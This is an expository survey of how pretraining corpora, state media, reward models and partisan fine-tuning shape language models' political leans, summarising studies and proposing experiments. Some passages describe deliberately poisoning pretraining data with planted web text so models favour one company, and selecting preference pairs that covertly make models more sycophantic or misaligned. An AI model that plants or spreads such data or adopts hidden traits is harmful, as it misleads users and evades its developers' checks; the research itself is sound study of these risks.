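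State media has never made up more than about 0.6% of English pages, but the share of those pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the increase came after mid-2024, when pages from independent broadcasters fell sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this fall to publishers blocking crawlers. They applied the 2025 ratings to every year, which exaggerates the trend a little. With the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

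The number of articles from each side of a conflict can be very unequal. To compare Russian and Ukrainian state media, Li and colleagues extracted claims from 215,984 English-language articles by Russian outlets and 4,066 by Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles describe Crimea as having "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian ones call this an annexation. A *Nature* study of Chinese state-linked media found that such text can affect a model's answers, according to UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web*.

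The TildeOpen developers removed some of this material. First, they excluded sites on blocklists of propaganda sources, such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator. They still found strongly anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western text in the Russian data, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters based on which words tended to occur together. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

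A blocklist targets particular publishers, and outsiders can check and dispute its entries. The cluster filter removes documents by subject, whatever their position. It would remove an exiled journalist's report on the invasion of Ukraine along with a state broadcaster's, and a gay Russian's memoir along with an attack on gay people. The filter may well reduce how much propaganda the model learns, but it leaves the model with less Russian-language text by critics of the government on the subjects where propaganda is most common. Training a second model on the unfiltered text would show how much each effect changes the model's answers.

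## How training data and later training give a model its default lean

Ceron and colleagues found correlations between training corpora and models' political positions, but the correlations don't show whether the text caused the positions. Researchers can test this by training a model further on text with a known slant.

### Six corpora and two small models

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news outlets and Reddit, making six corpora of similar size. The centrist Reddit text came from non-political forums. They used established media sources to test the effect of ordinary political writing, and they filtered out potentially hateful text to avoid creating hateful models.

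They then continued pre-training two small 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus separately, and gave the resulting models the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of writing replies, so for each proposition it completed the sentence "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response, which a classifier labeled as agreeing or disagreeing.

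Training on left- or right-leaning corpora generally moved the models in the same direction as the corpus. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 (liberal) to +10 (conservative). Most of the other shifts were small. More text and more passes over it did not push RoBERTa to the extremes, and its economic score stayed near the centre.

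Feng and colleagues conclude that social media affects models' social positions more, while news affects their economic positions more. Their averages for RoBERTa don't clearly support this. Reddit text changed the social score by an average of 1.60 and the economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61, so Reddit had the larger effect on both. Opposite shifts also seem to cancel out in these averages, since the six-point shift alone would make the average size of the shifts across three Reddit corpora at least 2.0.

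Kamal and colleagues raise a stronger challenge. They found that politically rich text moved compass scores no differently from neutral text. Both results can be true, because text can be full of politics without favouring a side. But their finding means that a single shift on the compass is weak evidence. The opposite shifts after left-leaning and right-leaning training are more convincing.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model's lean affects other work. They trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same examples of hate speech, then scored how well each version detected hate against different groups:

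| Earlier training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning versions did better on hate against minorities, and the right-leaning versions did slightly better on hate against white people. The differences are only a point or two, and the right-leaning Reddit version did worst on hate against men, which doesn't fit the pattern.

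When detecting misinformation, left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN, while right-leaning versions did the reverse. Overall accuracy changed little, from 88.8% for the original RoBERTa to 86.0% for the right-leaning Reddit version, so a company that checked only this measure could easily miss the slant.

### State media in the training data

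Governments produce one-sided text on a much larger scale. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) combines six studies to trace Chinese state messaging from web pages to chatbots' answers.

The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

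Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Those documents make up about 0.2% of all the Chinese documents, the same share Li and colleagues found when they identified state media by web address in a different corpus. Most of the copied text was on other sites, so a blocklist of state outlets would miss it.

Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so Waight and colleagues tested the models themselves for traces of state media. They gave models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included the state text or copies of it.

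To test cause and effect, the researchers continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then received the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 political prompts in Chinese with those of a version that had received only the post-training.

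After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than before almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. Part of the effect therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripts add to it. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

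The experiment probably overstates how much the same articles would matter in a commercial model. The articles came at the end of Llama 2's pre-training, and models tend to retain recent text better than earlier text. In a commercial model's training data, the articles would be mixed in with trillions of other words.

### Asking the same question in different languages

If Chinese state media affects commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English, because a model draws more on text in the language of the question. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other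 subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

Larger models showed a bigger difference. With other language models as judges, the figure rose from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, and from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern also held for real users' questions.

A language difference alone doesn't prove that propaganda is responsible, because people writing in Chinese may sincerely hold more favourable views of China than people writing in English. The researchers therefore looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their official language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models gave more favourable answers about the country's government in the national language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were slightly more favourable in English. The pattern did not appear in the same languages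 for questions about the United States or China, so it doesn't reflect a general tendency toward praise.

In September 2026, Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 112 languages. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times each, for a total of 67,200 responses. The score is

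balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance runs from −100 to +100, and a negative value means the model favours Ukraine. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin.

Chupilkin then scored countries by their official languages. Countries with scores closer to Russia's side tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). They also tended to support Ukraine less in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and to send it less aid relative to their economies (−0.71 between balance and aid across 41 donors).

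Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may have shaped the training text, but didn't trace any narrative through a corpus. Ordinary writers could have produced the same pattern by expressing the views common in their countries. The pattern could also come from the models' weaker grasp of some languages. A model that barely understands the statements would rate both sides about equally, which moves its balance toward zero and makes it look more pro-Russian. The score closest to zero, −27.3, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. Comparisons between widely written languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian, are less affected by this problem.

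State media gets into training data whether or not anyone aims it at AI, but someone could also plant text on purpose. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that some text that outsiders add to other people's web pages would survive the usual collection and filtering. In controlled tests, small amounts of such text made models favour one company over a rival. Post-training on clean data weakened the effect, more so in the larger models. The models were small by current standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

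### What preference training adds

Reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, can add a lean of their own. A common version assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the reward. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters. If a reward model consistently scores left-leaning answers a little higher than equally good right-leaning ones, training against it will push a language model to the left.

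In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score left-leaning and right-leaning statements differently. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of opposing statements, matched by topic and similar in style and length. Three open reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest model showed the largest gap, although the three also differed in their training data. GPT-3.5 may have written more convincing statements for the left, which would exaggerate the result.

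The researchers then removed human preferences from the process. They trained reward models from Pythia base models of three sizes, using four datasets that pair true statements or correct answers with false ones. One dataset covers science questions and another covers facts from Wikipedia. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the reward models still favoured left-leaning statements, and the lean usually grew with model size.

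Political examples in the datasets didn't cause the lean. They made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed them before training. Another possible cause was that the true and false statements were worded differently, in ways that happen to match left-leaning and right-leaning writing. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on one dataset, a set of basic facts written by language models, but not consistently on the other three.

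The lean may come from the base models. Fulay and colleagues' Pythia models had learned from The Pile, a corpus with more left-leaning than right-leaning text, and training on true statements could have strengthened associations that were already there. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence of this kind of inheritance, though not specifically for party politics. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma had different value biases, even when the researchers controlled the source and quantity of the preference data.

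*Reward Model Perspectives*, by contrast, found that across seven open reward models, the closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education, not with liberals. One model, UltraRM, appears in both studies, so much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in measurement. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two statements scored higher. *Reward Model Perspectives* converted the scores for all the options of a survey question into percentages and compared them with a group's answers. On the second measure, a reward model that scores every option about equally would resemble a group with widely spread opinions, even if it slightly preferred the left-leaning option.

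The same study tested three ways of steering the reward models by describing a group in the prompt. It reports almost no statistically significant effects, but its overall comparisons do pass a significance test (p < 0.001). The changes were small (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15) and usually didn't bring the scores closer to the group's opinions. A developer who wants a reward model to represent conservatives would probably have to retrain it, because prompting it to do so has little effect.

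### Whether post-training creates the lean

According to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier studies tended to find that post-trained models lean further left than their base models. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found a different pattern after giving the openings of 84 sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The post-trained model described the abortion debate from both sides and Medicare for All in neutral terms.

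Tam also scored each prompt along a partisan direction in the model's activations. Post-training reduced the range of these scores from 1.75 to 0.40. The direction remained, which fits Tam's earlier finding that researchers can still steer the post-trained model along it. However, Tam fitted the direction to the post-trained model, so the base model's scores may not measure partisanship accurately.

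Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies could come from questionnaires that force a model to choose a side, but this can't be the whole explanation. Röttger and colleagues found that ten models agreed more with Democratic than Republican voters in open-ended writing, and the *Washington Post* found one-sided answers without giving the models options to choose from. Still, it is too simple to say that post-training moves models left, because the same training can make a model less partisan in free text and more left-leaning on a forced choice.

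### Rival explanations of a left lean

The simplest explanation is that models lean left because their corpora do. It fits OLMo 3, whose base model showed the same pattern of positions as its corpus before any post-training. However, most of the corpora that Feng and colleagues used shifted models only slightly, although they were far more one-sided than an ordinary web corpus. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because their text had to change opinions the models already had, while pre-training from scratch forms them.

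The corpus explains differences between products less well. Large web corpora have similar political content, but in the *Washington Post* test, OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Google's did so in 7%. A difference that large probably comes from decisions made after pre-training, such as whom a company hires to rate answers and what it tells them to reward. Post-training data can also be more lopsided than web text, as OLMo 3's example dialogues are.

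Company rules have their clearest effect in China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that regulations there require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of their prompts. Even here, causes are hard to separate. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules at once.

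Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained reward models leaned left even though they did not learn from anyone's preferences between answers. This is the best evidence that human raters don't fully explain a model's lean, though they may add to it.

A third explanation is that accurate answers sometimes favour the left. In the United States, for example, people on the right are more likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, so a model that states it may look left-leaning. If this were the main cause, training for truth should produce the strongest lean on issues with a clear scientific consensus. Fulay and colleagues' regression makes it possible to check. Adding its overall effect of political lean to its effect for each topic gives the following differences, where a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher:

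| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The models trained on preferences fit the prediction fairly well, with their largest lean on climate change. The models trained on true statements don't fit it, because they favoured the left most on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values, and only slightly on climate change. Expert consensus may explain left-leaning answers to some factual questions, but it doesn't explain this pattern.

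Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, makes the strongest claim: that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The argument has three steps:

1. Developers train models to avoid harm, treat people fairly and tell the truth.
2. Avoiding harm and promoting fairness are central to left-wing morality. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out. Honesty requires accepting expert consensus, which the far right rejects more often.
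3. A model that follows the guidelines will therefore agree with the left more often, and removing the lean would mean making it less honest or more harmful.

Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment itself.

The second step is the weakest because people on both sides want to prevent harm but disagree about what counts as harm. An opponent of abortion considers it a grave harm to the unborn child, and a supporter of long prison sentences wants to protect future victims. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle either dispute. A model takes a side only if its training data or its developer's guidelines also supply a particular idea of harm. A developer could choose a different idea or have the model present both.

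Hagendorff also attributes the lean to post-training and says that base models don't simply absorb it from the internet. The OLMo 3 base model is evidence against this, since its positions leaned left before anyone had trained it to be harmless or honest. Google's model is evidence against the claim that the lean is inevitable, because it nearly always presented both sides in the *Washington Post* test. Hagendorff could reply that such balance is dishonest when the evidence favours one side. That objection is fair for the causes of climate change but weak for the death penalty, where honest people can agree on the facts and still disagree. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that guidelines that stress harm and fairness but omit loyalty and tradition will probably tilt a model's answers to the left.

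Researchers could test these explanations directly by varying both stages of training. They could pre-train one model on a left-leaning corpus and another on a right-leaning one, then train separate copies of each on preference data from liberal raters and from conservative raters, using the same two datasets for both models. If the final lean matched the corpus regardless of the raters, pre-training would be the main cause, and if it matched the raters, post-training would be. Adding a third dataset that rewarded only factual accuracy would show how much of the lean comes from training for truth.

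## Training a model on the text of one political side

Further training on partisan text, known as fine-tuning, can shift a small model's compass scores, as Feng and colleagues found with their six news and Reddit corpora. Other researchers use fine-tuning to build models that answer like one side's supporters even when the prompt contains no persona.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

The simplest method continues pre-training on a smaller, chosen body of text, adjusting the weights to lower the next-word loss:

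loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(word | earlier words)

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2 on Democrats' tweets and another on Republicans'. They compared how the models completed "Dr. Fauci is a". Fauci was the US government's leading infectious disease expert during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Democratic model gave "hero" a 10.4% probability of coming next. The Republican model gave it 2.1%, less than "liar" (3.0%) or "joke" (2.7%). In a tweet praising Fauci as a hero, that word would add 2.27 to the sum of negative natural-log probabilities under the Democratic model and 3.85 under the Republican model.

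The next-word loss rewards imitation but doesn't tell a model what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does, by using pairs of answers:

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, p₀ gives the original model's probabilities, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose the original model agrees with a tax rise 60% of the time and disagrees 40%. If left-wing training changes this to 90% and 10%, the term in brackets rises from 0 to 1.79, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61. Right-wing training uses the same pair of answers with the preferred and rejected labels swapped.

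Changing all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, leave the original weights W alone and add a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as W. The number α sets the strength of the correction. A developer can keep one base model and swap a left-wing adapter for a right-wing one.

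### Tweets from Democrats and Republicans

Jiang and colleagues classified users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They trained each 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 4.76 million tweets.

The researchers tested the models on 30 public figures and groups from an American National Election Studies survey of April 2020, in which 3,080 adults had rated each one from 0 to 100. Each model generated 1,000 continuations of prompts such as "Joe Biden is the", and a classifier scored their sentiment. The task was to identify, for each figure or group, which party's supporters had rated it higher on average. The table shows each method's best result across the prompt wordings.

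| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counting which side mentions the name more | 53.3% |
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| Original GPT-2 with a party persona | 77.3% |
| Searching the tweets for full names | 86.7% |
| GPT-2 trained on the tweets from scratch | 90.7% |
| Searching the tweets for surnames | 93.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie with a party persona | 93.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97.3% |

The fine-tuned models beat GPT-3 and the surname search by only about one item out of 30. Their error was on white people, whom the two parties' supporters had rated only about six points apart. GPT-3's two errors, on Fauci and Asian people, were also among the five items with the closest ratings. The lead also depends on the wording of the prompt, since the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell to 84.7% when the prompt contained only the name.

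The fine-tuned models copied heavily from their training data. Jiang and colleagues checked tweets generated from the best prompt and found that 65% of the Republican model's and 70% of the Democratic model's also appeared in that data. The models therefore worked partly like a search engine, which may be why an ordinary search did nearly as well. The test was also lenient, because a model could greatly exaggerate the gap between the parties and still score 100%.

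### From raw posts to contrasting answers

GPT-2 continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. To give newer assistants a political side, *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) paired social media posts with instructions. The right-leaning posts came from Truth Social and the left-leaning ones from Reddit. Llama 3 70B removed posts that didn't express the intended ideology, then wrote an instruction for each remaining post that the post could answer. The researchers used the resulting 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples to train adapters for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single graphics processor.

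Training on posts without instructions worked poorly. Adding instructions moved the models' political compass scores in the intended direction, but the models' writing was often weak. For example, one model agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, but the reason it gave was that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy.

The researchers then had Llama 3 70B write opposing answers to each instruction, which gave 2,800 pairs for the right-leaning model and 2,300 for the left-leaning one. DPO on these pairs produced longer, more coherent answers, but the models were now learning from Llama's portrayal of each side instead of from the words of that side's supporters. In one right-leaning example, the preferred answer recommends checking facts with Fox News and Breitbart. Training on such text could build in the exaggeration that personas produce.

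Contrasting answers for training can come from comments that politicians have already written. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 92,986 comments that Swiss parliamentary candidates wrote for smartvote, a voting advice application. Each prompt named a party, a language and an issue. The preferred answer was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same issue by a candidate from another party.

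Their method, ORPO, adds a second term to the next-word loss:

−log σ(log(odds(w)/odds(l)))

The odds of a comment with probability p are p/(1 − p). If the preferred comment has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.1, their odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and ORPO's odds-ratio loss term is 0.37. The term shrinks as the preferred comment's odds rise relative to the rejected one's. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't need a copy of the original model for comparison.

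The researchers tested the models on issues that had not appeared in the training data. MAUVE, the measure in the table, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones, and a higher score means a closer match.

| Model | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, party named | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, party named | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), party named | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned without rejected answers | 0.38 |
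| ChatGPT, party named and examples given | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with ORPO | 0.64 |

Training on contrasting comments with ORPO helped more than fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning alone did worse than putting a few examples in ChatGPT's prompt. When asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, ChatGPT gave nearly the same favourable answer for all four governing parties. The ORPO model's answer for the centre-right FDP left schools to the cantons, and its answer for the right-wing SVP rejected more support for low-achieving pupils.

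MAUVE scores probably also rise when a model matches the candidates' length and style, so the human comparison is a useful check. Annotators preferred the ORPO model's answers in about 60% of cases. It won 60% of the comparisons decided by accuracy but only 44% of those decided by nuance, so some of the gain in accuracy came with a loss of detail.

### Training in English, answering in other languages

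A developer who wants a conservative English-language assistant may not want to change its answers in German. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested whether a model's political opinions can be changed in English without changing them in other languages. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos and presented each with the answer options in both orders, which gave 20,000 training examples for each version of the model. The left-wing version learned to agree with the left-leaning statements and disagree with the right-leaning ones, and the right-wing version learned the reverse.

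Researchers trained adapters for Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), then tested the models on 239 voting-advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The models' answers shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. Training toward the right had a larger effect than training toward the left, because both models leaned left to begin with.

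The shift was less complete in open-ended writing. When asked for short opinionated statements, the right-trained versions still mostly leaned left, though less than the originals. Training a model to choose between "agree" and "disagree" may change those choices more than it changes the arguments the model writes.

The share of usable answers also fell after training, especially outside English. It went from 99.4% to 96.3% in English and from 98.1% to 86.5% in French. The comparison is rough because the figures before training average six models, while those after training cover only the trained versions of two. The trained models may have replied in English more often. Weeber and colleagues didn't test the models' general abilities.

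These results may not extend to more distant languages, where default leans can differ more. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) found average scores of −2.17 in Persian, −1.10 in English and +1.22 in Northern Sotho, where negative scores mean left or libertarian. Gurgurov and colleagues also found the strongest left-libertarian lean in English and more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. Languages with different defaults could still shift together. For example, English and Turkish answers could both move two points to the right.

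### Spillover between issues

Training on one issue can also change a model's answers on others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 partisan answers to questions on a single topic, after removing questions that touched on the study's other topics. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made it lean strongly right on science.

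Training Llama 2 on even 100 right-leaning examples about gender and sexuality moved it to the right on economics and race, though not on immigration. Mixing 1,000 partisan examples with 52,000 ordinary ones didn't prevent this spillover. GPT-4 both wrote the partisan answers and graded the results, so its grades might have reflected its own writing style. But the models' positions on the Political Compass Test, which has its own scoring formula, moved in the same directions.

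Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found spillover from much milder text. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions and answers that never mentioned parties or politicians, then measured its political lean on ten unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. They used a scale from 0 to 1, on which a negative shift means a move to the right.

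| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a diversity focus | 50 | +0.152 |

All the politically trained models scored within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so a company that checked only for lost abilities would miss the political shift. Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the left-wing model's shift. It reduced the right-wing model's shift more, leaving a significant effect on only two of the ten subjects.

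The size of the effect depends on the model and the test. Gemma 3 12B shifted by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On OpinionQA's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-wing training and to +0.07 after left-wing training.

Training seems to have weakened the right-wing economics model's general caution as well as moving it to the right. Its extremism score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that probed for hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that probed for hard-left ones, where 0 means no extreme content.

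In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of Qwen 2.5 32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both changed in similar ways and in no clear political direction, becoming more supportive of both gun rights and abortion. The models' explanations were often incoherent. These results could be due to the models learning to state any preference at all, or to their becoming less reliable. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, opposite training data moved the model in opposite directions.

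In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the spillover between topics. They compared the activations of left-trained and right-trained versions of four models. About 4% of the neurons examined differed strongly regardless of the training topic, and under 1% differed only for particular topics. Copying the first group's activations from a right-trained model into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. Freezing those neurons during training reduced spillover by about 20% on average, so most of it must have another cause.

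### Whether raters' politics pass through neutral data

If Democrats and Republicans differ slightly but consistently in which answers about cooking and travel they prefer, a model given preference training on one party's choices might acquire that party's politics, even though the data isn't about politics. Researchers call the transfer of a trait through apparently unrelated data subliminal learning.

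Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a version of it with animals in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. One copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy calculated how much more probable each sequence became when it was instructed to love cats. The sequence with the largest gain was used as the preferred answer and the one with the smallest gain as the rejected answer. After training on these pairs, the first copy was more likely to choose cats as its favourite animal, and reversing the pairs made it less likely. The method also worked for lions but was weaker for pandas.

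Ordinary preference data can carry such signals too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small model to score 740,000 existing pairs and select 25,000 that favoured a hidden trait. DPO on the selected pairs made other models more sycophantic or more misaligned, although earlier work had found that pairs chosen this way look unrelated to the trait. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the result closest to politics. One model chose among nearly identical photographs for another model's training data, and its choices could shift the second model's preferences toward a political figure.

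In all three experiments, a model selected the data specifically for the trait. Human raters choose answers for many reasons, so any political signal in their choices would be much weaker. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that models trained with DPO learn biases that real annotators share, but the biases it tested in their ratings concerned length and formatting, which are visible in the answers.

None of these experiments grouped human raters by party. A direct test would have Democrats and Republicans rate the same non-political answers, train several models on each group's ratings, and give every model a political survey. It would need several models per group because two training runs on the same data can produce different survey answers.

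### What training adds to a persona prompt

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of prompting and training. The researchers steered four models toward 13 groups, including Democrats and Republicans. They turned OpinionQA questions into conversational requests, wrote a response for each answer option, and marked the response that matched a group's most common survey answer as the preferred one. This gave 28,170 training pairs per party. The table shows results for new questions on which the groups' most common answers differ, averaged over all the attributes.

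| Method | Matches the group's own answer | Matches another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One-line persona | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO separated the groups most, and more for party than for any other attribute. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and DPO roughly doubled the difference. Training also changed how readily the models flattered users or gave in to them on unrelated questions, and the changes varied by group. DPO did less harm of this kind than ordinary fine-tuning.

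The persona was at a disadvantage because it was a single label, while the trained models learned from thousands of answers. Prompts that contain examples compare better with training. They beat ordinary fine-tuning in the Swiss study, although the two methods were tested on different models, ChatGPT and Llama. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, five examples in the prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects. A prompt is therefore the better tool for a user who wants conservative answers only about taxes. Training is more useful when the model has to hold a position across many subjects without a long prompt, but it leaves the user no instruction to inspect or delete.

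### Learning from the loudest users

Prolific writers can dominate a party's posts just as they dominate web corpora. For example, a party might have 100 supporters on a platform. Ten oppose a trade deal and write 36 posts each about it, while the other 90 support it and write one each. The corpus then contains 360 posts against the deal and 90 in favour. A model that fits this corpus perfectly will generate posts against the deal 80% of the time, although only 10% of the supporters oppose it.

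The selection rules in these studies could make the problem worse. Jiang and colleagues excluded anyone who followed politicians from both parties, which probably removed many moderates. Before they cut the Democratic total to match the Republican one, they had an average of 66 tweets per Republican account and 41 per Democratic account. Both models rated the Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang highly, which they attribute to Twitter's unrepresentative users. Agiza and colleagues' filter selected posts that expressed the intended ideology, so it would probably drop a Republican's post in favour of gun control.

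Taking the same number of posts from each user would correct the imaginary corpus, but it wouldn't add supporters who never post. The Swiss comments come from identified candidates with a declared party, who may be more committed than the people who vote for them. Surveys reach quieter supporters, but disagreement within a party can be lost when researchers turn the answers into training data. If 55% of Republicans choose one answer and 45% another, Zhao and colleagues' method marks the first answer as preferred in every training pair. Suh and colleagues train on the full distribution of survey answers, which keeps the minority's share but teaches the model only percentages, not how either group would explain its view.

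## Combining a large model with a pool of community models

Fine-tuning gives a model one political side at a time, so a developer who wants to represent another group has to train the model again. *Modular Pluralism* proposes leaving the large model unchanged and giving it comments from a pool of smaller community models, each trained on one community's text. The large model can be a commercial one, as long as its owner reveals the probabilities of its answers. If a group is missing, the developer trains another small model and adds it to the pool.

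### From a question to an answer

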